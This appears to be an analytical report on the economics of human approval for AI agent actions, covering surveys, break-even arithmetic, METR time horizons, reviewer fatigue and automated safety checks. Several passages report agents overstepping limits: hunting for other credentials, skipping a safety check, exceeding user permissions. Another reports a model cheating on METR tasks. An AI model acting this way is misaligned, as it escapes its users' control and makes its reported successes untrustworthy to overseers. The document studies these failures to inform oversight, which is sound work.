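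Of the 140 respondents to the August survey, 16% worked for organisations without autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. Even in a random sample of that size, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The sample was not random, because the respondents in each month were a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat's readers and panel members. VentureBeat found the rise in firms keeping human review statistically significant, but a significance test cannot correct for a change in who chose to answer.

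Plumb did check one such change. Final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August, but the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. In an earlier wave in June, reported by Machine Learning Times, the overall share was two-thirds. Firms are unlikely to have become more willing to drop review in July and then much less willing in August, so differences between the samples probably explain some of the movement. Firms did have a reason for caution. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that an AI feature had passed those tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. The survey does not establish whether this changed anyone's policy.

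Agents can also become more common while firms keep approval in place, so the number of agents in use is a poor substitute for the number of unapproved decisions. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller firms the share stayed at 22%. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 developers and technology workers by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. Workplace use of agents had risen sharply over the year, but most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy.

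### Common errors

Most of the detailed usage figures come from Anthropic, which sees only its own traffic. If an insurer writes software with Claude and settles claims with another company's model, Anthropic's data will include only the software work. Anthropic's sample of tool calls also overrepresents jobs with many steps, because each step gives the job another chance to enter the sample.

Software accounts for nearly 50% of the tool calls in the February study, but computer and mathematical occupations make up only 4% of US employment. This mismatch can distort an estimate for the whole economy. Suppose that 40% of actions go unapproved in software and 10% in all other work. A sample split equally between the two would give an average of 25%, while weighting by employment would give about 11%. Employment is only a rough stand-in for the number of decisions, but it represents the economy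 better than one company's traffic does. Anthropic says it is an open question whether other fields will follow software, since people can test code by running it, while checking work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

People can also review an AI system's work at a stage that usage data don't cover. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, while people remain responsible for the final analysis. If each agent takes one step without approval and a person then does the final step, nearly 99% of the steps are unapproved. That figure overstates how much is delegated, because the person still handles the most important part. Counting nominal approval as real oversight leads to the opposite error. Usage data alone rarely reveal either error, so a forecaster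 also needs to find out what happens to the output before it takes effect.

Many surveys mix what firms do with what they plan or would accept. According to Millares (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*, 98% of business leaders told the cloud company Caylent that they would let agents change production systems by themselves, given the right safeguards. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 61% of leaders expect most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, but all 501 respondents worked for firms that were already at least piloting agents. In a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders, sponsored by two companies that sell automation and cloud services, only 6% fully trusted agents with core business processes, according to Fortune (2025). The 98% and 6% figures differ mainly because the first measures what leaders would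 allow with safeguards, while the second measures how many already fully trust agents.

VentureBeat's 56% combines the 32% of agent-using organisations that already allowed unreviewed changes with the 24% that were still building towards them. The 32% represents about 38 respondents, who allowed such changes only for specific low-risk agents or tasks. A statistical office could avoid self-selection by surveying a random sample of firms, but it would also have to ask about past decisions of one kind. It could ask, for example, "Of the last 100 refunds your firm paid, how many did a person approve first?"

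## How to work out when human approval is worth its cost

Usage data show where people have already stopped approving each action. To predict where they will stop next, a forecaster can compare the losses a reviewer prevents with the cost of the review.

### The break-even rule

A review prevents a loss only if the system has made an error and the reviewer stops it. The average benefit of reviewing one decision is therefore the error rate, times the detection rate (the share of errors the reviewer stops), times the loss per error. The costs are the reviewer's time, the delay, and the good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Approval pays when:

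error rate × detection rate × loss per error > reviewer's time + cost of delay + cost of good actions wrongly refused

Suppose a retailer's AI agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, a clerk catches half of the errors, and each error costs $200. Reviewing a refund saves 0.01 × 0.5 × $200, or $1 on average. If the clerk earns $30 an hour and takes two minutes, the review also costs $1, and the retailer only breaks even. Any further cost means that approval loses money. For example, if the clerk wrongly refuses one refund in 200, and each refusal loses $40 of future business, every review costs another 20 cents on average.

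The table shows the average benefit of a review when 1% of decisions are wrong.

| Loss per error | Reviewer catches 10% | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.02 | $0.10 | $0.18 |
| $200 | $0.20 | $1 | $1.80 |
| $2,000 | $2 | $10 | $18 |
| $20,000 | $20 | $100 | $180 |

If a review costs $1, the retailer should drop approval where an error costs $20, even if the clerk catches nearly every error. Where an error costs $2,000, approval is worth keeping even if the clerk catches only one in ten. Where an error costs $200, the decision depends on what share of errors the clerk catches, so a forecaster needs a measured detection rate.

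If the agent improves until only 0.1% of its decisions are wrong, every figure in the table falls by 90%. A clerk who catches half the errors then breaks even when a mistake would lose $2,000, up from $200. As systems improve, approval should therefore disappear first from decisions where a mistake would lose little money, and later from those where it would lose more.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads fields from financial documents. Under this condition, no single confidence threshold suits every field, because errors cost more in some fields than in others. Review can also be so expensive, or leave so many errors uncorrected, that it would not be worthwhile even if the software were always wrong.

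The rule treats review time and detection as fixed, but a clerk who looks for longer will usually catch more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to find the error than the one before. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to put right if it escapes. Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 0.85%, which is 5 ÷ (600 − 10). Above that level, each tenfold fall in the error rate shortens the ideal check by about 11.5 minutes. As AI improves, a sensible firm will therefore gradually shorten its reviews before it stops them altogether. Falling review times could be an early sign that approval is about to end, although they could also mean that it has become nominal.

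A firm also needs evidence that the agent's error rate is low enough. Lijo calculates that the number of checked, error-free cases needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the break-even error rate. The retailer breaks even at 1%, so it needs about 300 correct refunds in a row. If each error cost $20,000, the break-even rate would be 0.01% and the retailer would need about 30,000. Firms that make few, expensive decisions may never collect that many, and they could have to start again when they adopt a new model. Part of the deployment overhang may therefore exist because firms lack this evidence, so people still approve the actions of agents that are already good enough.

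### How review limits speed

Even if every review is worthwhile, approval limits how much faster the work can go. If a report used to take ten hours and reviewing it takes one, the work can speed up at most tenfold, however fast the machine writes. If the machine also takes an hour, the speed-up is fivefold. The speed-up equals the old time divided by the sum of machine time and review time. Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

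*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from real occupations, indicates how much human review limits the speed of AI work. Experts took 404 minutes to do a task, and graders took 109 minutes to review one. Lijo calculates that if someone reviews every output, the work can go at most 3.6 times faster with GPT-5, and 3.7 times faster with a model that answers instantly. OpenAI's announcement that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts counted only the model's time. GPT-5 is now well out of date, but a better model barely raises the limit because review takes nearly all the remaining time. A manager who knows the work may review it faster than the graders did.

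The number of reviewers must also grow with the number of agents:

reviewers needed = agents × actions per agent per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes in a working day

If a clerk takes two minutes to review each refund, an agent that proposes 120 refunds a day creates four hours of reviewing. One clerk on an eight-hour shift can keep up with two agents, so a retailer with 1,000 agents needs 500 clerks, who cost $120,000 a day. If the agents become five times faster, the retailer needs 2,500 clerks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software, where review capacity does not grow just because agents can write more code.

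If the retailer doesn't hire, a clerk who can review 240 refunds a day but receives 300 falls behind by 60 a day. After 20 working days the backlog is 1,200 refunds, or five days' work, and customers wait a week for their money. The break-even rule should count that wait against approval. Approval can therefore stop being worthwhile simply because volume has risen, even if the agent's error rate and the clerk's skill stay the same. Hiring solves the problem for refunds, but hiring is much harder if only an experienced specialist can do the reviewing.

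### The gap between automating and verifying

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around this shortage of reviewers. They argue that people's capacity to verify work, rather than intelligence, will limit growth once agents can do most tasks. The model has five parts:

1. The cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge. More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate.
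2. The cost to verify a task is an expert's wage, times the feedback delay, divided by the expert's experience. Feedback delay is the time until the result shows whether the work was right. It is a fraction of a second for code that fails to compile, but years for a venture-capital investment. Experience helps because an expert can often foresee the result, but it may not lower the cost if it also makes the expert much more expensive.
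3. Each cost has a limit. Automation is worthwhile if it costs less than a person's wage, and verification is affordable if it costs less than the budget for making that task safe.
4. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that pass both tests.
5. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify.

The two tests divide tasks into four zones. The numbers below are invented, for an economy of 100 tasks.

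| | People can afford to verify | People cannot afford to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 40 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 30 tasks |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: 10 tasks | Pure tacit zone: 20 tasks |

Paying refunds probably belongs in the safe industrial zone, because customers soon complain about mistakes. Corporate strategy may belong in the runaway risk zone, because an agent can write a convincing plan in minutes but its results take years to appear.

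Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, of which agents can do 70 cheaply and people can afford to verify 50. The measurability gap is the difference, 20 percentage points. But ten of the verifiable tasks are too expensive to automate, so people can afford to verify only 40 of the 70 tasks that agents can do cheaply. The other 30 are in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is a net figure and that the danger comes from the zone, so a forecaster should count the tasks in the zone.

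Firms may automate tasks in the runaway risk zone anyway if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose an error does $1,000 of damage, of which the firm bears $100. If 1% of actions are errors and reviewers catch half of them, a $1 review prevents $5 of damage on average but saves the firm only 50 cents. The firm gains by dropping approval, although keeping it would leave everyone together $4 better off per review. In the model, firms spend more on verification when law or insurance makes them pay for more of the harm, and as little as possible when they pay for none of it.

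The same conflict can arise inside a firm. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to AI and how hard to check the result, with separate payoffs for the worker and the institution. A reviewer who does the checking but doesn't bear the consequences of errors may check less than the employer would like.

Catalini and colleagues think that keeping a human in the loop is unstable because verification gets harder to supply just as there is more to verify. Computing power can grow quickly, while experts take years to train. Junior staff learn to recognise errors by doing routine work, which agents take over first. In the simplest version of the model, halving people's practice eventually halves their experience and, if wages stay the same, doubles the cost of verification. Experts' corrections also become training data for the systems that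 replace them.

Some evidence supports the argument about junior staff. Catalini and colleagues cite a finding by Brynjolfsson and others of a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the model, but it doesn't show there will be too few good reviewers later. Catalini and colleagues suggest training people on realistic simulations to make up for the lost practice.

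The model predicts the direction of change but not its speed, because its parameters are not estimated from data. The widening gap largely follows from the model's assumption that computing power keeps growing while people's capacity to verify stays limited. The zones also don't directly account for how often agents make mistakes. The runaway risk zone would therefore include tasks that firms leave unverified because there are hardly any mistakes to catch, along with the alarming ones, where checking is too expensive.

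### Whether better tools make judgement more valuable

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, argue that better tools can make full automation less attractive. They distinguish opportunity judgement, the ability to see what is worth improving, from payoff judgement, the ability to choose the right action once the facts are known. A person can adapt both to the case at hand, but an automated system loses some of that flexibility because someone has to specify them beforehand.

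Small losses of flexibility can add up. Suppose a product designer has an 80% chance of spotting a worthwhile improvement at each step and stops after failing to find one. The designer will make four improvements on average. An automated system that is 10% worse at spotting them has a 72% chance at each step and will make about 2.6 on average. It would have to gain 56% more from each improvement to match the designer. If it also judged payoffs less well, it would need to gain even more, although it might still be the better choice if it were much cheaper or more consistent.

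Better tools make the designer more productive, so a fully automated system has to perform better to compete. Agrawal and colleagues call this a paradox and think it helps explain why AI has automated some routine work, such as fraud detection, while people still work alongside it in medical diagnosis and strategic planning.

The paradox depends on the questionable assumption that improving the tool helps the person but leaves the automated system unchanged. The same language model often powers both, and a better model may also adapt better to unusual cases. Catalini and colleagues similarly reply that the flexibility gap will shrink as systems learn from records of experts' decisions. They add that someone who can judge one agent's output cannot judge the output of a hundred agents at once.

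Even if Agrawal and colleagues are right, their argument supports keeping people involved in the work more than it supports having them approve each action. The designer uses judgement to decide what to improve, and an agent could then carry out hundreds of steps without asking. Claude Code's users already divide the work this way, making most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions. More valuable judgement also makes a reviewer's time more expensive. If the two-minute reviewer earned $90 an hour instead of $30, approval would break even at a loss of $600 instead of $200, so fewer decisions would justify it.

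### Cheaper checking and AI checkers

Firms could keep human approval for longer if checking took less time. In Lijo's example, a firm has reason to stop checking once the agent's error rate falls below about 0.85%. Halving the time it takes to find an error would lower that threshold to about 0.42%.

Software can also help reviewers decide what to check. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six kinds of financial document work through four AI models and measured how much of the output a person would have to check to keep errors below 1%. Without any indication of the model's confidence, a person would have to check all of it. When the models cited their sources and stated their confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. When the models also checked their own work, the share fell to 44%, but each task took nearly twice as long. Errors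 then stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 set-ups, which is too small a difference to mean much, but the self-checking clearly added little benefit.

If reviewers check only half the output, each can handle roughly twice as much. But most of the documents were synthetic, and so cleaner than real ones. On summaries of real filings, the models' stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

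Better displays may save reviewers time without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In the break-even rule, the time saved lowers the cost of approval but leaves its benefit unchanged. However, the extra confidence is a concern if it leads people to check less.

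AI checkers could weaken the case for human approval by leaving fewer errors for people to find. Suppose 1% of actions contain an error that would cost the firm $1,000, and a human review costs $1 and catches half of these errors. Each review is then worth $5. If an AI checker first removes 90% of the errors, the human review is worth only 50 cents and the firm should drop it. If the AI removes only half, the review is worth $2.50 and the firm should keep it. Even $2.50 may be too high, because the errors an AI checker misses could also be the ones people find hardest to see.

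Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the agent it checks. One model's mistake may look right to another with similar training, so the checker's approval would create false confidence. They assume this effect is large but don't measure it.

Lijo tested a different weakness by having one Claude model check financial briefs drafted by another. He had planted wrong figures in 30% of the drafts. When he told the checker that only 3% were wrong, it let errors through in 9 of 40 briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The checker corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the failures came from misplaced trust rather than an inability to see the errors. The test can't show whether the models share blind spots, because the drafting model hadn't made these mistakes itself.

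Firms can reduce the risk by using checks that don't depend on a model's opinion. Macedo found that 35 of the 50 published designs for coding agents relied mainly on automatic tests or fixed rules, and only 11 on a model as judge. Where a model has to judge, he recommends using a different model from the one that did the work. Human approval may last longer in fields such as law and medicine, where automatic tests are scarcer.

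### Approving only some decisions

An organisation doesn't have to choose between approving everything and approving nothing. Suppose the retailer pays 900 refunds of $20 and 100 of $500, and that a wrong refund costs its full amount. With the same 1% error rate, 50% detection and $1 reviews, the results are:

| Policy | Cost of review | Losses prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every refund | $1,000 | $340 | −$660 |
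| Approve none | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Approve only the $500 refunds | $100 | $250 | +$150 |

Under the best policy, 90% of the refunds are issued without human approval, so a field could reach the majority point in a forecast even if every firm keeps human approval where it matters most.

A spending limit can fail if someone splits a large refund into several small ones, so firms often need a daily limit or a list of approved recipients too. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a test by a company that sells such controls, with no forbidden payments in 69,297 runs with a fixed rule and 140 in 76,842 runs without it. But such a rule doesn't stop a payment that is permitted but mistaken.

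Another option is to require approval only for irreversible steps. An error that someone can undo usually does less harm, so approval is less likely to be worthwhile. About 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, and at two minutes per approval, a person would spend 16 minutes on every thousand calls, instead of the 33 hours needed to approve them all. This works only if the software recognises the irreversible steps and someone notices the other errors while they can still undo them.

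Errors that spread can justify reviewing some actions even if each action does little harm by itself. For example, if an agent records a wrong address, later orders may go there too. In a simple model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the cheapest policy is to review either everything or nothing if errors don't spread. If they do, reviewing only some actions may be cheapest. In one example, the harm from a single action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. That result implies that if a review costs $1, this policy saves only about two cents per action compared with reviewing nothing. A firm could reasonably decide that such a small saving isn't worth the trouble.

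Random sampling is mainly useful for detecting changes in the error rate. If all refunds are equally risky, approving a random 5% of them brings 5% of the benefit for 5% of the cost, so sampling saves more than it costs only if full approval would too. A retailer that checks 300 refunds a month should find about three errors if the agent is wrong 1% of the time. If it finds twelve, the true rate may be nearer 4%. Full approval would then be worth about $4 for each $1 review, and the retailer should bring it back. Catalini and colleagues consider sampling inevitable because the number of expert reviewers can't grow as fast as the amount of work that agents produce.

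Sampling also finds kinds of error that an AI checker never flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target if people reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 did if ordinary reviews also continued. When AI flagged all the errors it was able to detect, the numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because it still could not detect some types of error.

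## How to estimate the system's errors and what a reviewer catches

Applying the break-even rule requires measuring how often the system makes a harmful error and what share of those errors a reviewer stops. Researchers and vendors publish figures for both, but most come from software work, and many measure something slightly different.

### How errors build up over a long job

If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and a single wrong step spoils the job, its chance of finishing a 100-step job is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

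| Steps done correctly | 10-step job | 100-step job | 1,000-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can do jobs ten times as long with the same success rate. If the share of steps it gets right rises from 99% to 99.9%, a 100-step job goes from usually failing to succeeding nine times in ten, though someone testing single steps would hardly notice the improvement. Users could therefore become willing to hand over whole jobs quite suddenly.

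In this simple model, the agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that it gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and fixes 90% of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the 100-step job succeeds 90% of the time. Rechecking its work helps this agent as much as making a tenth as many errors would.

Attempts to recover can also do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. Another failed a safety check before a software release and retried with an instruction to skip it. A test that checks only whether the job got done might score both as successful recoveries. Rechecking also doesn't help after an irreversible step, such as sending an email to 5,000 customers.

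In figures from OpenAI, agents' success rate falls less with task length than the simple model predicts. That model assumes the same risk of failure for every hour of work, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that staff delegate to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. Squaring 46% gives 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the agents finished 35% of them. Recovery from errors may explain part of the difference. Staff also choose which long tasks to delegate, and probably avoid the ones they expect to fail.

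### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measure of how long a job agents can manage is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR usually takes an average of their successful times as the task's length.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks suspicious successes for cheating.
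3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen as the threshold. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A firm needs a much higher success rate than either before it drops approval. The retailer in the earlier example breaks even at an error rate of 1%, which corresponds to a 99% horizon. If the curve through GPT-5's two figures kept its shape, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute.

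METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are very similar. If so, the length of task that systems can do reliably enough to run without human approval will grow about as fast as the published horizons, but will be much shorter at any given time.

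Headline time horizons have grown quickly. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons*, METR fits an exponential trend and finds no sign of a slowdown. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model. METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a five-hour horizon becomes about 50 hours in a year.

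The trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few long tasks and some of the human completion times were guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double a model's horizon or cut it by more than half.

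A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in success rate can change the estimate a lot, so the half-minute figure above is only a rough guide.

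Cheating creates a larger problem. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks in June 2026. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of them a robust measurement. An agent that cheats passes an automatic test without doing what the test was meant to check, so firms that rely on such tests instead of human approval can mistake cheating for success.

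### How agents do on real work

METR's older tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

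Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the tasks staff delegated may have been impossible, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, and that another company's models may be further ahead. Even so, the gap is a strong reason not to infer a firm's error rate from a benchmark. Agents that finish 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, but reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, must be failing many short tasks too.

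The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often an agent's work on freelance projects that clients had paid for is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the index's launch scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

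That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, on work much closer to what businesses buy. But a client who accepted every project without checking it would still get work worse than a professional's more than half the time. The index doesn't measure how much worse, which matters because a slightly dull logo does far less harm than a wrong set of accounts.

Failing at a task is also different from causing harm. If an agent can't settle a claim about a kettle and passes it to a clerk, it has failed at the task, but the shop loses only a few minutes. If it pays the wrong customer, the log may still record a completed task. The error rate in the break-even rule should count only wrong actions that would take effect without a reviewer. To estimate it, a shop can have the agent propose refunds for a month while experienced clerks decide the same claims without seeing its proposals, and then investigate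 every disagreement.

### Whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time

Two agents with the same average success rate can deserve very different amounts of trust. Suppose each succeeds half the time, but the first always succeeds on half of the task types and always fails on the rest, while the second has a 50% chance on every task. A firm could let the first agent work without approval on the tasks it can do. It would need to check all of the second agent's work, since that agent has only about a 3% chance of getting a task right five times in a row.

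Real agents fall between these extremes. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50% horizon. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability was therefore predictable once METR had tried each task a few times. GPT-5 is an old model now, but the method still applies. An assessor should run each kind of task repeatedly and report how many the agent always completes, as well as its average success rate.

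Averages over different kinds of work are just as misleading. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference (running a finished model). A company that knew only the average might review the training-run checks too much and the inference coding too little.

### Why overseers get worse at overseeing

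In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system does, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when the system needs help.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that the fatigue described earlier leads people to take shortcuts within a session, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests, and that over months or years people also lose the skills they need to recognise a bad answer. A break can restore attention, but people need practice to regain those skills.

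They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on signs of user approval. If a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next reviewer even less careful. The loop is a hypothesis, but there is evidence for one part of it, that users prefer models that agree with them.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent proposes an action in the middle of a plan that the user must keep in mind. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The evidence for long-term loss of skill is still thin, since part of it comes from developers' own reports and early studies of essay writing. The evidence for lapses of attention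 within a session is better, but the largest experiment on it comes from a company that sells coding agents.

### The tester experiment

Before making an automated check the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

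The testers stopped it 143 times (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of this table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The column of commands the check allowed is the most useful for judging whether a person should review what an automated check lets through. The testers stopped six of those 116 commands, or about 5%. Adding a human reviewer after the check would have raised the combined detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. By the break-even rule, if 1% of actions are wrong and a review costs $1, a reviewer working alone pays for itself when an error costs more than about $735, but the same review after the automated check does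 so only when an error costs more than about $17,500.

Testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits the fatigue explanation. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

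The study's setting limits how far a forecaster can generalize from the 13.6%. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or project of their own to protect, and some may have reasoned that nothing there could do any damage. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the experiment to justify the new default. The figure is good evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, but it is a poor estimate of how many errors an accountant would catch in a ledger.

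Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use when its staff examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions could be very different. Users also chose their own settings, and a model graded the harm.

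The check did worse in an earlier test. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user allowed, and the version then in use missed 17% of them. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. An instruction to "clean up the PR", for example, covers tidying a proposed code change but not overwriting the project's history. Anthropic conceded that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

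The same test shows why a detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. A fast first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage reviewed whatever the first had flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The tester experiment gives no false-alarm rate for people, because Anthropic reported only how they responded to dangerous commands.

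### What approval rates can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in an earlier article. The rise could mean that users have become less careful or that the agent now proposes fewer bad actions. We can't tell which without knowing how many of the proposed actions were bad. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and a user refuses 30, those 30 may include all ten or none.

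The much higher rejection rate for plans, 39%, may reflect their timing and subject. A plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes what the user wants built, which the user knows better than anyone. A permission prompt may come after dozens of others and concern a technical command. Many of the rejected plans were probably just not the design the user wanted, so the higher rate doesn't show that users catch more danger in plans.

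### When human checks help

The best evidence for human approval comes from economics research. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents use four sets of health and population data to carry out whole studies, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. The agents worked without interruption in half of the 200 main runs. In the other half, a lead researcher had to approve the research question, then the method for separating cause from coincidence, and finally publication. The researcher made the first two decisions before seeing any results, so an attractive finding could not influence either one.

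Three experts who weren't told which system had produced each study found critical failures in 72% of runs without human decisions and 16% of runs with them. Both systems used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was widest on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rate fell from 88% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that human checks matter most on material that is rare in the model's training data, although they couldn't observe that data.

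Human decisions don't account for all of the improvement, because the system that included them also used fixed code to handle data and calculate results, while the other system let the model write its own code. Zhu and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes in another 80 runs, 20 for each combination. The table shows the share of runs that failed.

| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
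|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

The failure rate was 15 percentage points lower with human decisions in the runs with fixed code, and 25 points lower in the runs without it. Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with human decisions and 21 of 40 failed without them. The difference is encouraging, but with so few runs it could be due to chance.

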